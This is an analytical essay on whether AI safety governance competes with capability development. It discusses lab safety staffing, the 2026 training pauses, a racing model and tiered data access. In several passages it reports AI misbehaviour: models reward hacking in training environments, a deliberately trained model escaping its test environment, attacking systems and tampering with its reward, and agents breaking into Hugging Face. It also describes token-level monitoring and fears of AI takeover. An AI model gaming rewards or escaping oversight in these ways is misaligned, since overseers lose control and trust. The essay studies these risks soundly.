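The British government and Wellcome have promised much more money for the general idea. They would put up to £600 million into a health data research service that gives researchers one secure route to national records, according to the Clinical Services Journal's *Government and the Wellcome Trust to invest up to £600m*.

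### Does trust pay the bill?

A broader argument for paying is that governance will earn back its cost, because people buy more of a technology they trust. In *Assuring Intelligence*, an article for the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen says that the United States built such trust in aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals and could do the same for AI.

Nguyen's argument rests mostly on aviation. A federal board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, while a separate scheme legally protects people who report near misses. Foreign airlines adopted American standards because insurers and partners demanded it. American airlines opposed the reporting rules at first, but in Nguyen's account their safety records later gave them an advantage over competitors. Nguyen uses finance mainly as a model for AI auditors, who should be as thorough as financial auditors.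 The comparison with pharmaceuticals is barely developed, though it would be the hardest test of the claim because drug regulators can keep a product off the market.

Nguyen does not measure how much any of these systems increased sales. Air travel also grew because flights became cheaper, and the article does not separate the two effects. Hoffman (2026), in *Accountability and Governance Are the Foundations of Trust in AI*, draws the same parallel with aviation, again without figures. He discloses ties to Paladin, whose institute published the policy primer he recommends.

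The nearest thing to evidence about AI is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages people's email and calendars. It spread rapidly in January 2026, and within days researchers found serious security flaws in it. Nguyen points out that businesses have since banned it, and infers that products without assurance can only spread so far. But Riley reports that millions of people began using it, and that many found it more useful than any earlier AI tool. It seems that consumers will adopt an agent nobody has vouched for, while companies with more to lose may not. A better test, which nobody appears to have published, would be to offer the same model to similar hospitals, give half of them an independent audit report, and compare how many in each group bought it and at what price.

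Even if trust raises sales, an individual lab may not profit from building it. Suppose five labs could each join an accident-reporting scheme at a cost of 10. Each lab that joins makes buyers a little more confident in AI generally, which is worth 6 to each of the five. A lab that joins alone pays 10 and gets back 6, so it stays out. If all five join, each pays 10 and gets back 30, but each would still do better by leaving, because it would save 10 and lose only 6. Nguyen recognises this problem, writing that "no group of firms can force rivals to participate", and asks Congress for $50 million to $100 million a year for independent evaluation.

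The problem is smaller when buyers can tell which lab has been audited, because only that lab then gains their trust. Nguyen hopes that large companies will require audits in their contracts and that insurers will charge less to cover audited systems. This could work for a hospital choosing between two models, but it works less well for accidents, since a disaster at one lab is likely to frighten the customers of every other lab, including labs that paid for audits.

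### What a legal duty changes

In the invented example, a lab that joins pays 10 and gets 6 back, so a fine of more than 4 for staying out is enough to make every lab join. The law only has to make reporting cheaper than refusing, even if reporting on its own still loses money.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports a similar national requirement. Such a requirement benefits a company that already pays for some outside assessment, because its rivals would have to pay too. OpenAI's version would also replace state laws on the same risks. Under this plan, CAISI would test the most capable models before release but could not block their release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems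 that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. That would make part of the shared benefit of evaluation private, because a developer that skipped it would lose a very large customer.

An audit law creates demand for auditors, but not necessarily for enclaves or ABC. A developer can comply by giving the auditor a desk and a laptop, and will pay for secure computing only where it is cheaper or protects secrets that a contract cannot. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would hire its own auditor, who would have a reason to keep the client happy. Nguyen raises the same concern about evaluators who depend on the labs for money.

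The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with data. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data. Kochetkov observes that copyright holders cannot independently inspect that data, so the summary is their only routine source of information. He examined forty laws, rulings and policy documents from 2019 to 2026 and found none that creates a general duty to tell authors that a developer has used their work. Developers can meet the Act's duties by producing documents, which costs much less than rebuilding a model around its sources.

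A stronger law could give copyright holders the right to ask whether their work is in a training set. Developers would then have a reason to pay for governed access, which would let them answer without handing over the data, much as EleutherAI did when it let outsiders query its training set through PySyft. They would still not need ABC, because a search of the training data works just as well when the model cannot be divided.

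## The case that governance competes with capability work

Resources that a developer uses to pass audits, answer investigators or secure its servers can't also go toward a better model. As the budget example showed, this trade-off can exist even if oversight also helps capability. The case for competition is strongest for resources a lab can't quickly get more of, such as computing power, skilled staff and time.

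### Computing power, staff and time

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its models. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing being monitored. A lab with a fixed number of chips would therefore get about a sixth less monitored work from them. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on its most capable models, the kind of training that has produced much recent progress. The loss across the whole company is smaller, because a lot of its computing, such as pre-training, doesn't involve a model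 acting through tools.

A lab can buy more chips, but not at short notice. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic must book much of its capacity years in advance. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

Skilled staff are also hard to replace, because the people who know how to train a leading model are often the best at finding what is wrong with it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* warns that many of its goals will need large efforts across many departments. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving more than 100 others, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

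Time is an even harder constraint, because a lab can't buy more of it. Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. A delay of any given length also forgoes more progress as development speeds up. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

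Falling behind may also be hard to reverse. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If that is right, a lab that gets there six weeks after a rival might find that the rival's lead has grown.

### Spend more, or slow down less?

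People who agree that safety and capability compete draw opposite conclusions. Some think safety is losing and want labs to move resources towards it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, complains that investment in safety roles looks "like a rounding error compared with the money going into" making AI systems more powerful.

Others fear that safety might take priority over capability. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. On this view, a country that regulates its labs heavily will lose the lead to one that doesn't.

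In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. But he does want developers to slow down. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A company has an interest in describing its choices as sacrifices, though he would have less reason to do so if safety work had no commercial cost.

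Olson and Vance disagree mainly about what the resources achieve. Knowing what share labs devote to safety can't settle this, because 5 per cent might be too little if the remaining risk is grave, or too much if the money produces only paperwork. But a sensible argument about the share still requires some idea of its size.

### What share goes to safety?

Olson's estimate comes from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. The labs declined to give her staff numbers, so Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It identified 373 out of more than 11,000 employees. These figures imply at most 3.4 per cent, though the column, which also appeared in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, doesn't give a percentage.

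The count could be wrong in either direction. It includes fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws), many of whom a company wouldn't list as staff. But it leaves out people whose public profiles don't mention safety and people who work on safety for part of the week. Anthropic objected that the estimate of 119 safety staff there "materially understates" the true number. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their figures too low, but none of the three companies offered a better figure. Even if Glass.ai found only one in three safety workers, they would make up only about 10 per cent of employees.

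Another way to estimate the share is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), also posted on the forum LessWrong, covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The study used Google's Gemini to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety work had changed.

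Anthropic's share fell clearly over time, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. The author thinks the share should be "very high" and concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic from scratch on their current output might rank them equally.

The study infers a lot from titles, and a short title may not reveal whether a paper is about safety. The method also gives a brief post the same weight as a year's work by twenty people. OpenAI's 59 posts cover about ten years, or six a year, so a few posts can change its trend. The companies also publish in different ways. DeepMind's index includes a lot of scientific research unrelated to language models, and Anthropic puts much of its safety work on a separate alignment site, which the study seems to have missed. The fall in Anthropic's share may partly reflect where its researchers post.

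Secrecy causes a bigger problem, because labs publish safety research more readily than the methods that make their products better. Suppose a lab has 100 safety projects and publishes half of them, and has 900 capability projects and publishes a tenth of them. It would publish 50 safety papers and 90 capability papers, so safety would make up 36 per cent of its papers but only 10 per cent of its projects. If the lab later became more open about capability work, its published safety share would fall even if it did just as much safety work as before. The study's author acknowledges that Anthropic's capability staff may simply have become more vocal.

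Neither estimate measures computing power, which accounts for much of a lab's spending. Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they allocate it, and no leading lab appears to publish an audited safety budget. Anthropic's $8.95 billion covers both running Claude for customers and all kinds of research. To separate out the safety spending, an auditor would first have to decide how to classify work that serves two purposes, such as repairing a faulty training task, and that decision could change the total considerably.

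In 2023 OpenAI formed a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Within a year both leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike said on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to new products, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised share.

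Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of computing power could have shrunk, because the promise covered only 20 per cent of what the company had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's computing power had since grown fourfold, that amount would be 5 per cent of the new total. The episode is some evidence of rivalry within a lab, since a team that had been publicly promised resources apparently lost out to product work. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, described something similar when he resigned in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". People who resign in protest aren't representative of staff, but they see how managers settle such conflicts.

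### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the conflict became visible from outside, because both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their capability work to improve safety.

Anthropic began its largest shift of staff in early April, months before the summer's incidents, after judging that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, more than the 119 people Glass.ai had counted as its entire safety staff. Some researchers also temporarily left pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers were away for ten weeks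 on average, the move took 1,500 engineer-weeks, or nearly 29 engineer-years.

In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the tasks and scoring programs it uses for reinforcement learning. The summer's incidents led to further pauses at both companies.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month from April |
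| Anthropic | Most new product features | From spring, mostly until early summer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks in summer, longer for some |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

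OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". When the company restarted its largest run, it kept holding back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

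These disruptions are real, but they affected some work more than others. The 150 engineers built products, so moving them delayed features more than it delayed the underlying models. OpenAI also moved its safety and alignment research to the new secure systems first, so capability research waited longest. Nearly all the work strengthened each company's control over its own models, so little of it was governance infrastructure. A lab can't tell from a six-week pause to secure its weights how much letting in an auditor would disrupt its work.

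The commercial damage is hard to find. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, which was slow by its own standards, but he blames unpopular Claude models and competition from OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI did better in the same quarter even though it paused training in August. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. A single day's price can move for many reasons, so this doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, though they evidently didn't regard it as a disaster.

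Labs have been less willing to commit to such pauses in advance. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Its stated reason was what would happen if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on. Futurism noted that Trump officials were reportedly threatening at the time to cut Anthropic off over its limits on military uses of Claude, which put a $200 million Pentagon contract at risk.

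Whatever the motive, a company would have little reason to withdraw a promise that didn't constrain it. Yet nine months later Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had given up the obligation to pause but was still willing to pause at its own discretion. That willingness is less useful than an obligation to a rival deciding whether to slow down too, because the rival can't plan around another company's discretion.

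### Did weak infrastructure cause the pauses?

The same events also support the opposite reading. Perhaps capability work lost time in 2026 mainly because the labs lacked oversight tools they should have built earlier.

Both companies' accounts contain evidence for this. Anthropic admits that its tests of unreleased models had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the testing environment. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to all runs that used tools, and later had to remove shared services that might have been vulnerable. When a company has to stop work to add safeguards it left out earlier, the whole delay can't fairly be blamed on governance.

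The freeze on training environments is the clearest example. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing new environments faster than its systems could check them. Some contained tasks that a model could score well on by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, and others contained broken tasks. During the freeze the company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using and reinstated them only after repairs. In February it had already discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had begun reward hacking.

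Repairing these environments presumably helped capability as well as safety. A model that earns its reward by fooling the scoring program isn't learning to do the task, and a task that nobody can complete honestly wastes computing power or teaches the model to cheat. Anthropic tested the effect on safety by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, that model broke out of its testing environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations. The experiment doesn't show how much less the cheating model had learned about real programming, so it doesn't measure how much the repairs helped capability.

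Better records could help decide between these readings. OpenAI reviewed its paused workloads one by one. If it published how long each had stayed paused and how well isolated it had been beforehand, outsiders could compare the restart times. If the well-isolated workloads restarted in days while the rest took weeks, that would support the view that weak infrastructure caused most of the delay. If they waited just as long as the rest, the delay came mainly from the decision to impose a stricter standard.

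Another test is whether a lab's pauses get shorter with later models. They should if the lab can reuse good infrastructure, but they will keep recurring if it has to rebuild safeguards each time models improve. The evidence so far leans slightly towards recurrence. Anthropic spent the spring hardening its security and still wanted six more weeks in November to protect its model weights and improve alignment. But a year is a short record, and the company says it raised its standard for the new model, so the second delay may have achieved something the first did not.

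A lab's managers would care most about the total resources each option uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building secure systems in 2025 would have taken 1,000 engineer-weeks, and that building them in a hurry in 2026 took 1,500 and idled a training run for a month. Then delay used more resources, and building early would have sped up capability work over the two years combined. But it would still have taken 1,000 engineer-weeks from other projects in 2025. Some demands are also permanent, such as the 20 per cent for monitoring. Weak infrastructure may explain why so much work was needed all at once, but a lab that had built everything on time would still have diverted some resources from capability work.

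### A race in which safety slows you down

Even if early spending is cheaper over two years, a lab may be unwilling to fall behind in the first year. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team i has a random capability cᵢ between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level sᵢ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest cᵢ − sᵢ wins, so each unit of safety cancels out one unit of capability. The winner's system is safe with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

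Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the system is safe, while at 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level s. A team considering slightly more safety gains 1/n for each extra unit, because it wins one time in n and its victory would then be safer. It also loses 1/μ of its chance of winning, and each victory it loses to a rival costs it e × s. The two effects balance when 1/n = es/μ, so

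s = μ/(ne),

up to the maximum of 1. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time. With two teams it would be fully safe. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous, while a larger μ makes it safer, because differences in skill then matter more than differences in caution.

OpenMined's argument amounts to saying that the model leaves something out. If good oversight brings in data, staff or customers, part of the cost comes back. Armstrong and colleagues don't include such a return, but it is easy to add. Let each unit of safety return b units of capability to the team that paid for it. The team's score becomes

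c + bs − s = c − (1 − b)s.

An extra unit of safety now costs only (1 − b)/μ of the chance of winning, and the balance shifts to

s = μ/(ne(1 − b)),

again up to 1. Dividing the new score by 1 − b gives c/(1 − b) − s, which is the original score with capability stretched by a factor of 1/(1 − b). Adding the return therefore has the same effect as raising μ, and fits the original finding that a race is safer when skill counts for more. The table continues the example with five teams.

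| Return on safety, b | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.6 or more | 1.00 | 0% |

As long as b is below 1, safety still slows a team down, so the race still discourages safety, but less strongly. In this example the teams choose full safety once b reaches 0.6, even though 40 per cent of what they give up for safety never comes back, because they also care about avoiding a disaster. With ten teams, b would have to reach 0.8. A partial return can therefore do a lot of good. This is a better result for OpenMined than the budget example, where a lab that cared only about capability bought nothing unless the investment paid for itself.

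Nobody has measured b, but Amodei offers informal evidence that it is above zero. He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when recruits gave this reason to the companies they had turned down, those companies became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". These recruits raise a lab's capability, though he gives no figures. Once every lab has copied the practice, it no longer attracts people to one lab over another.

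That difficulty is general. If a unit of safety returned b units of capability to every team, not only the one that did the safety work, all the scores would rise together, b would drop out of the comparison, and each team would face the original race. A data network open to every lab would have this effect, since more hospital records would improve everyone's models and leave the pressure to cut corners unchanged. Data owners could change this by admitting only labs that passed an outside audit. The return would then go to the labs that had invested in oversight, but only if enough owners of valuable data turned the others away.

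Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader can set its safety level no higher than Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team. Above that level, the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake. A team that knows it is barely ahead therefore takes more risks than one that is unsure, which fits Amodei's worry about labs only a few months apart. This creates a problem for outside evaluators, because a published study of how fast a lab is moving also informs its rivals. But the model doesn't let teams inspect each other's safety. If evaluators could confirm that a rival was keeping an agreement to slow down, teams might be able to make agreements that the model rules out.

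A law can remove the penalty more directly. If everyone has to adopt at least 0.8 units of safety, each team at that level loses the same 0.8 from its score and the order of the teams doesn't change. Labs outside the law's reach can still gain on the rest, and the model supports this part of Vance's argument. Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months at most, so a rule that bound only American labs would have to delay them by less than that to leave them in front.

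The model simplifies a great deal. It assumes a single winner and a single moment of danger, but real labs release models every few months, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before there was a winner. It also assumes that each team knows how much it must give up for each unit of safety, which OpenAI and Anthropic were still working out in 2026.

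## Is faster capability a benefit or a cost?

OpenMined assumes that more capable AI is good, so it treats a tool that improves both capability and oversight as doubly valuable. It lists extra data, computing power, evaluations and capability side by side as things that attribution-based control (ABC) would unlock. Yet in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said the industry needed to pace its progress. If they are right, faster capability growth is partly a drawback, and a tool that causes it has to improve oversight enough to make up for it.

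### How a tool that helps both could do harm

The objection to OpenMined's assumption has four premises:

1. ABC, or something like it, would make AI more capable.
2. More capable AI can do more harm if oversight stays the same.
3. ABC would also close some gaps in oversight, which would reduce harm.
4. The extra capability would add more danger than the better oversight would remove.

It follows that ABC would leave the world less safe even though it would improve oversight. OpenMined's own argument includes premises 1 and 3, and premise 2 is hard to deny for skills such as hacking, so most of the disagreement is about premise 4.

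In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) treat risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by moving away from the town, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. In AI, greater capability usually increases the hazard, while monitoring reduces exposure to it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the multiplication sign only to show that the factors interact. To get numbers, we can assume that danger equals Kᵃ × m, where K is capability and m is the share of harmful behaviour that oversight misses. The exponent a sets how steeply danger rises with capability. The table shows how far m must fall as K rises just to keep danger constant.

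| Exponent a | If capability rises 5% | If capability rises 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 9.3% | 30.6% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 42.1% |

If oversight now misses half of all harmful behaviour, a is 2, and ABC raises capability by 20 per cent, then oversight must miss no more than about 35 per cent. Nobody has measured a, and it probably varies from one use of AI to another. Even a high a only slightly weakens the case for a tool that barely affects capability. For example, the double-blind tests of Google's Gemini model gave evaluators information about the model without improving it.

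The table applies to harms that people can recover from. Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide risk by the ability to cope, which they say may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system. In that case, no ordinary improvement in monitoring would offset the extra hazard.

### Choosing what to speed up

In 2002, Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers behind the racing model, proposed slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. He calls this principle **differential technological development**. The order in which technologies arrive matters. For example, a vaccine does much more good if it comes before the engineered virus it protects against than after it.

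Someone who accepts this principle would start OpenMined's programme with confidential audits and searches of training data, because they help overseers and add little capability. A network that feeds private text into general-purpose models would come later, if at all. However, a secure facility built for audits can also run the training jobs. Sharing equipment saved money in the earlier budget example, but here it makes it harder to have one use without the other.

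Hendrycks and Mazeika use the related term **capability externality** for an increase in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety research. General capabilities, such as reasoning and planning, help with almost any task. Hendrycks and Mazeika would judge safety work by whether it improves the balance between safety and capability, so a project that makes a model slightly safer and much more capable could fail their test.

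The increase in capability is one of the main arguments for ABC. How much it also counts against ABC depends on the kind of data it brings in. Hospital readmission records improve predictions about patients. But company emails and software projects might improve a model's planning and programming, which would also help an agent break into a server.

Safety-minded AI companies can still speed up capability progress. Amodei argues that Anthropic has more influence over its rivals' safety practices when it leads the industry, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's lead encourages others to race to superintelligence too, while the safety standards they copy from it remain "woefully inadequate".

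### Capability gains that look like safety gains

It is easy to mistake a capability gain for a safety gain. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often safety benchmarks could lead to this mistake. They ran 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and combined each model's results into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which scores vary most. That score captured about 71 per cent of the variation. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean that the more capable model always looked safer, and −100 per cent that it always looked less safe.

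| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting human-written tricks to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
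| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could train a bigger model, report higher scores on these benchmarks, and present them as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They also reject the idea that capability makes AI safer overall, because more capable models are more truthful but also have greater potential for misuse.

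The biosecurity figure is close to true by definition, since a model that knows more biology scores lower. It doesn't measure whether a model with good safeguards would help an attacker. Correlations across models also can't show whether a method makes a particular model safer. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which combines a model's accuracy with how well it judges its own uncertainty. It had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy across chat models, yet it may still be a fair way to compare two methods on one model. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are out of date, though anyone could repeat the method on newer models.

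The method is useful for judging OpenMined's claims. If a model makes fewer false statements after hospitals join the network, it may simply have become better at medicine, so a test of ABC's effect on hallucinations needs a comparison model of similar ability. But making a model bigger doesn't give data owners the power to withdraw their data. By Ren and colleagues' standard, the control ABC gives owners is therefore a better candidate for real safety progress than the data ABC attracts.

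### Cancer scans and dangerous viruses

The value of extra capability also depends on what it is for. OpenMined complains that hospitals' refusals hold back cancer detection. Suppose that ten hospitals agree to let a developer train a tumour-finding model on their scans inside an enclave. Such a specialised model could not plan a cyberattack. The main dangers are leaks, misuse by insurers and wrong diagnoses. Nearly all of these fall on patients, whom the hospitals have a duty to protect. If the hospitals refuse, doctors will miss some cancers that the model would have detected.

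If a few laboratories held unpublished measurements of how changes to a virus affect its spread, a model trained on them might help researchers design vaccines, or help someone make the virus more dangerous. *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* has one sentence on such data, which acknowledges that some biological datasets need strict access controls. The paper treats this need as one of the barriers that keep data out of AI, but keeping out the most dangerous data may be the right result.

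**Tiered access** is a way to do this without closing off all of biology. It sorts data by the harm it could enable and sets stricter conditions for the more dangerous tiers. For example, most genomes could stay open to everyone, vetted researchers could train models on riskier data inside an enclave, and a small top tier could be off limits for training. DNA synthesis companies already do something similar by screening orders for signs that a customer might be making a weapon, according to Shevlane (2022). *Structured Access* also mentions calls to build locks into the synthesis machines.

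Shevlane also explains why dangerous data needs tighter control than medical facts. A hospital can publish an average while keeping each patient's diagnosis private, but no amount of technical know-how enables only good uses. He would therefore let people use a tool without letting them copy or modify it. By this reasoning, keeping the laboratories' measurements secret during training isn't enough, because the finished model is itself a tool. The laboratories would also need a say in who uses it and a way to stop anyone from taking its weights and retraining it.

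Tiers work only for data that is not already public. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for its DNA model, Evo 2. But many of these genomes and the model's weights are public, so others can train the model on them.

The hospitals and the laboratories could use the same enclave, since either could withhold the key to its data. The hospitals would use it to permit something they now refuse, which speeds up capability progress, while the laboratories could use it to enforce a refusal. The enclave's effect on safety therefore depends a great deal on who holds the keys and what they want.

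### Does it help to have many owners?

Supporters of ABC reply that it would give control to thousands of data owners instead of a few people at each AI company. OpenMined also thinks ABC would let democracies draw on vast amounts of data and computing power without a centrally controlled "AI Manhattan Project". On that view, the extra capability is itself a protection, because authoritarian states would otherwise get ahead. But OpenMined's software is free and open-source, so those states could use it too.

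Spreading control does limit a developer that needs data from many owners for the same project. If a model of a rare cancer needs data from all ten hospitals, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A developer couldn't carry out such a project against the owners' wishes, but a good project would also fail about two times in three.

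A developer seeking dangerous data may need only one owner to approve the request. If ten laboratories hold similar measurements and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of approving a reckless request, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues later named this problem the unilateralist's curse. More owners make the problem worse, so having many owners, which restrains a developer in the hospital case, offers little protection in the laboratory case.

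Charging for each use adds to the problem. If a laboratory earns $10,000 from a request that carries an expected harm of $1 million, spread evenly over a million people, the laboratory's director bears about $1 of the harm. A director with no ill intent could approve far too many requests because nearly all the harm falls on others. Hospitals have a milder version of this problem because their own patients bear more of the harm and can complain or sue.

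One remedy is to require two keys for the top tier, one from the laboratory and one from a public biosecurity body. Secure multi-party computation could enforce this, and Shevlane notes that governments could regulate decisions about access. The second key would let the public body block a use that the owner wants to sell, but not force an owner to open its records, a power that many investigators of AI companies need. A government that wanted both powers would have to write a rule for each, which the technology would then enforce.

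### The calls to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, and didn't all agree that anyone should use it, although Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported the letter as a plea to slow down. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than panic in a crisis.

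About six weeks later, Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower improvement in capability, partly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research on current models could now greatly reduce the risk.

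Amodei wants governance infrastructure for almost the opposite reason to OpenMined. OpenMined wants oversight tools that bring in data and so speed up AI. Amodei wants evaluators inside each company because nobody could otherwise verify that the company had kept a promise to slow down. On his view, oversight and capability can still be complements, in the sense that powerful AI is worth more to society when people can slow it safely, but that gives no reason to want capability sooner.

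In November he proposed legislation that might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If each model must complete the wait before it is used to build the next, a 90-day rule allows about four generations a year however fast the models work, while a 14-day rule allows 26. Anthropic's present wait would therefore matter only if self-improvement became extremely fast. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, considers even the stronger proposals too weak and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

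Slowing down would also do harm, as Amodei accepts. He hopes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a year's delay would lead to a million deaths that faster AI would have prevented. The delay would still save lives in expectation if it cut the probability of a catastrophe that killed a billion people by more than 0.1 percentage points, since 0.1 per cent of a billion is a million. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown could both accept this arithmetic and still disagree about whether a delay would reduce the probability at all.

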